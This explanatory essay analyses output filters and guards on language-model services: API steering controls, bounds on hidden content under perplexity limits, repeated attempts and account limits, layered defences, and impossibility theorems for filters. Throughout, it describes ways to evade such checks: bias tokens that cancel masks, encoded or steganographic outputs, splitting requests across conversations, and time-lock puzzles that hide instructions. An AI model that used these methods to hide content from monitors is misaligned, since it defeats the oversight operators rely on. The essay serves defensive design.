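Developers can supply a response's opening words, bias tokens or change sampling settings only if the provider allows it, and providers have been withdrawing these controls. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended supplying the opening words as a "powerful technique". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models now accept supplied opening words, and all others return an error. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5.

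On the models that still accept an opening, the service returns only the continuation, so an operator who wants to check the whole text has to add the opening back first.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject any temperature, top-p or top-k value other than the default. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that developers should omit these settings and can't force either model to call a tool.

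OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still lists token biases from −100, which bans a token, to 100, which makes it the only choice. But support varies by model. In 2025, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, listed token biases, temperature and top-p as unsupported for reasoning models. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. OpenAI doesn't let developers turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model probably rejects both settings.

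Callers can still steer the model in other ways. Developers can write Claude's earlier replies in a conversation, which the model then reads as context. They can also require a data format that limits a value to a fixed list of options. The output-side restrictions don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

An operator who accepts token biases from customers has to make sure that those biases can't undo a mask. If the mask subtracts 100 from a banned token's score, a customer can cancel it by adding 100. Setting the score to minus infinity prevents this, because no finite bias can raise it.

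A caller who could force every token could make the model write any text, but would have to know the text beforehand and so would learn nothing new from it. The text can still do harm if someone else trusts it, for example by taking it for the model's own opinion or letting a program run it as a command.

### Counting the texts that can pass

A length limit and a perplexity threshold together put a ceiling on how many different texts can pass. Suppose a text $w$ has $n$ tokens, where $n$ is at most $T$, and its perplexity is at most $p$. Since perplexity is the text's probability raised to the power $-1/n$,

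$$P(w) = \text{PPL}(w)^{-n} \ge p^{-n} \ge p^{-T}$$

Each text here includes its end-of-sequence token, so no complete text is the beginning of another, and the probabilities of all complete texts sum to at most 1. If $N$ texts pass, then

$$N p^{-T} \le \sum_{w} P(w) \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le p^{T}$$

For example, if the limits are three tokens and a perplexity of 2, every text that passes has a probability of at least 1/8, so at most eight texts can pass.

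With 200 tokens and a perplexity of at most 20, the ceiling is $20^{200}$ texts. Such numbers are easier to compare in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice. This ceiling is $200 \log_2 20 \approx 864$ bits. The table shows how it changes with the constraints.

| Constraints on a response | Bits of choice, at most |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 3,322 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens banned | 3,319 |
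| 200 tokens, perplexity at most 20 | 864 |
| 200 tokens, perplexity at most 10 | 664 |
| 100 tokens, perplexity at most 20 | 432 |
| 200 tokens, perplexity at most 20, and a guard that rejects 99.9% of what is left | 854 |

The perplexity threshold of 20 excludes all but about one in $10^{740}$ of the possible 200-token strings, though nearly all the excluded strings are gibberish. The remaining strings can carry 864 bits, enough in principle to encode sixteen 16-digit card numbers. Halving the length halves the bits, so a short length limit restricts hidden content far more than a list of banned tokens does.

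The true number of passing texts can be well below the ceiling. If a model always gave four tokens equal probability and all others zero, only $4^{200}$ texts would be possible, or 400 bits. An operator can also set a ceiling without measuring perplexity by using top-k sampling. With $k = 20$, each token has at most 20 options, which again gives a ceiling of 864 bits for a given request.

This bound limits how many texts can pass, not how harmful they are. The texts that pass may include clear instructions for making a poison, and someone who wants them needs only one such text. By contrast, the guard in the last row removes only ten bits, but the texts it rejects could include every harmful one.

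The bound also doesn't stop an attacker from concentrating improbable text in a few tokens. Under a whole-text perplexity threshold of 20, a 200-token response can have a total surprise of 864 bits. If 190 of its tokens have a perplexity of 8, they account for 570 bits, which leaves 294 for the other ten. Each of those ten can then have a probability as low as one in 700 million, which permits almost any string. If the same threshold applies to every 10-token window, the ten tokens can total only 43 bits.

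### One ceiling for each request

If the scorer takes the request $c$ as input, it uses $P(w \mid c)$, and these probabilities sum to 1 for each request. Each request therefore has its own set of up to $p^T$ passing texts.

A user can make a text probable by asking the model to repeat it. A perplexity threshold therefore excludes no text completely if the model can repeat anything.

If a scorer doesn't see the request, the same set of texts passes for every request, so rewording the request can't enlarge that set. Such a scorer raises more false alarms, though. The ceiling still applies to each response separately, so ten responses of 200 tokens allow 8,640 bits, ten times as many as one.

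### Repeated attempts

Successful attacks accumulate in the same way as a streaming guard's false alarms. If each attempt independently has a probability $q$ of getting an unsafe response through, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. Each response counts as an attempt. OpenAI's reference allows up to 128 responses per request, and a request for all 128 would succeed 72% of the time at the same rate.

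To keep an attacker's chance of success below $\varepsilon$, an operator could allow each account at most

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

attempts. For a 10% chance, that is ten attempts if $q$ is 1% and 105 if $q$ is 0.1%. Ordinary customers send far more requests than this, so a plain cap on requests would be unworkable. It is better to count flags.

Suppose that 1% of an attacker's attempts succeed, the guard flags 90%, and the other 9% produce nothing useful. If the operator closes the account at the first flag, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then is $1/91$, or 1.1%. If the operator waits for the fifth flag, the chance is

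$$1-\left(\frac{90}{91}\right)^5 \approx 5.4\%$$

Closing accounts at the first flag would give a harmless customer with 1,500 conversations a month and a false-positive rate of 0.05% a 53% chance of losing the account within the month. Closing them at the fifth flag would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, though it would be higher for a customer whose false alarms cluster around one subject.

The limit also works only if the operator can tell who is making the attempts. With five flags per account, an attacker needs about 18 accounts to get back to a 63% chance of success. Opening 18 accounts is easy if a service asks only for an email address, and much harder if it checks identity documents or payment details.

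Companies that resell access to a model make this harder, because the provider sees their thousands of users as one customer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe user profiles, introduced in October 2026, which let a reseller tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole company. OpenAI asks developers for a stable identifier for each user and suggests deriving it from a username or email address, so a person with several addresses could have several identifiers.

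Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and someone who finds a reliable method can share it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk vulnerability in the test of Anthropic's production classifiers took 30 hours to find. If its finder had published it, other people could have used it on their first attempt until Anthropic blocked it. Per-account limits slow the search for such a method but do little to prevent its reuse.

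### When layers multiply

If two checks miss harmful text with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability $m_1 m_2$. Two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the same two checks would together miss 5.5%. If they made exactly the same errors, the second check would add nothing.

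Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers and the guarded model to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the study of accidents. Each slice has holes, but the next slice will usually stop whatever passes through the one before it, provided the holes are in different places.

Guards trained on the same data tend to miss the same harms. StreamGuard, for example, was trained on Qwen3Guard's scores and probably misses some of the same harms, so running both would protect less than their separate results suggest. Two guards with the same written policy will also both pass anything the policy omits.

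Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence can help even when their training data is the same. For example, Anthropic's probe complemented its text classifiers, although all of them learned from the same kind of examples.

Very different checks can do better than independent ones. Suppose half of an attacker's harmful responses are encoded and half are fluent, and the checks miss the following shares:

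| Responses | Missed by perplexity filter | Missed by guard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Fluent | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 4.75% |

The combined figure is under 5%, well below the 25% obtained by multiplying the two averages, because each check is strong where the other is weak. The table's calculation treats errors as independent within each half. This result strengthens the case for running a perplexity filter, which takes little compute, alongside a guard.

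Multiplying figures from separate tests can give the wrong answer when attackers adapt. The figures describe a fixed mixture of responses, but a persistent attacker looks for text that both checks miss and then produces more of it. An operator should therefore measure how often harmful text passes the complete system when people are trying to defeat all of it.

Extra layers also add false alarms. A second guard that misses the same harmful outputs as the first, but wrongly flags different harmless ones, would make the service worse and hardly any safer.

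### What disguising an answer costs

A defence can reduce harm even when an attacker gets past it, because the attacker may have to accept a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of quality in Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that involved disguising the output.

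GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model kept about 15% of its normal above-chance accuracy under one attack and about half under the other. Most of its answers were wrong in both cases.

An expert may recognise a wrong answer and ask again, but a novice usually can't.

The large gap between the two results is also a reason for caution, as Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. The test covered one model from 2025 and used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much ability a stronger model would lose or how disguise affects long written instructions. An operator would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, because a loss that protects against misuse today could shrink with the next release.

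### What theory rules out

Several theoretical results show that no filter can be perfect. Their assumptions determine how much they matter in practice.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins by applying Rice's theorem, a basic result about computation, to programs, which models often write. The theorem is that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. "Does not behave as malware" is such a property, so no filter can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves as malware.

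The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines and bounded outputs, but they point out that malware detection is hard in practice too. Even where the theorem applies, a filter could classify most programs correctly, or reject every program it can't verify.

Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that the user may be able to reverse it when the filter can't. It also counts a transformed version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can reverse the transformation. Any text that the filter permits could therefore be a transformed version of a forbidden one. The filter can't detect whether it is, so it has to permit everything or nothing.

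Taken literally, this result would forbid even "good morning", which can stand for a recipe only if the user's codebook already contains the recipe. If the information has to come from the model, the response must be long enough to carry it, and the counting bound applies. The result also assumes that the model transforms its answer without mistakes, but Claude Opus 4 evidently couldn't do this without losing accuracy. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the result concerns filters that see only the output, so it doesn't cover a filter that also reads the request, such as an exchange classifier.

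Their third argument is harder to answer. A person can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter can then classify every piece correctly and still fail to prevent the harmful combination, as in the tests of Claude Fable 5.1.

Glukhov and colleagues show that even a model permitted only two different outputs could convey any text, one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 1,500-character text would take 12,000 conversations. Limits per account matter here because that many nearly identical conversations are easy to notice, even if each one is harmless on its own.

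To combine the pieces, the user also has to know which ones to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues note that pieces as small as letters would tell the user nothing new. The argument therefore applies more to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice.

One way to close this gap is to approve a fixed list of inputs and outputs and check every combination in advance. But 1,000 approved outputs form about 166 million combinations of three, and a model limited to that list would be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. They would let trusted users work without filters and limit which tools and data untrusted text can reach.

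### Harm that a filter cannot compute

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters with limited computing time. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A well-known version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large prime numbers, $r$ is a smaller number, and $t$ sets the difficulty. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

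For example, let $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The slow way takes ten squarings and gives 16. The puzzle's creator can first reduce the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ modulo $6 \times 10 = 60$, which leaves 4, and then compute $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large $t$, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

Ball and colleagues first prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exists a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. Each harmful prompt hides its instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

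A stronger theorem holds for outputs. For every model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful but can't be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. The harmful content is hidden in the random choices between plausible words, the same freedom that the counting bound measures. The text follows the original model's probabilities almost exactly, so a perplexity threshold can't detect it either.

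These theorems prove only that such models exist, and don't show that ordinary models behave this way. Someone would have to build the second model for this purpose, or training would have to produce it by accident. The output result also defines harm by an "oracle", a judgement that neither the model nor the filter can consult. An ordinary recipient couldn't solve the puzzle either, so the theorem doesn't describe a person who receives a hidden recipe. It better describes an answer whose bad consequences nobody can foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

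The paper also covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. The limit on these filters depends on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive a filter that edits prompts in the same way.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. They defend their artificial constructions by pointing to the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed contrived. That is a fair reason to take such results seriously, but the proofs concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover probes. The proofs also include no estimate of how often a filter would fail with a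 model whose developer is trying to make it safe.

### Raising the cost of misuse

The usual reply to these results is that an imperfect defence is still practical if it makes misuse difficult and unreliable enough that few people succeed. Locks and virus scanners work the same way.

Sharma and colleagues' argument about novices and weapons is a specific version of this reply. If a novice needs accurate, detailed answers to most questions, a defence can succeed by making the answers unreliable, vague or incomplete. An occasional unsafe answer, or a series of disguised answers that are often wrong, wouldn't be enough for the novice. The theorems don't contradict this, because they prove that some harmful text can pass, but not that useful answers to a long list of questions can pass with little effort.

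The argument depends on attacks being a heavy burden for the attacker, but the attempts themselves are cheap. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an attempt with 1,000 tokens in each direction costs 4.8 cents. A hundred attempts would cost $4.80, and the 198,000 attempts in the test of Anthropic's production classifiers would cost about $9,500, which an organised group could easily afford. Most of the burden therefore has to come from skilled work, lost accounts and the risk of getting caught. Models that can automate the search for attacks reduce the need for skilled work, which makes the other two more important.

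The reply is also weaker where a single output does the damage. A thief can use a password that leaks on the hundredth attempt as easily as one that leaks on the first, and an agent needs to run a destructive command only once. A 1% failure rate is too high in these cases, however much effort each attempt takes. The operator instead has to keep the password out of the model's context and deny the agent permission to delete the files.
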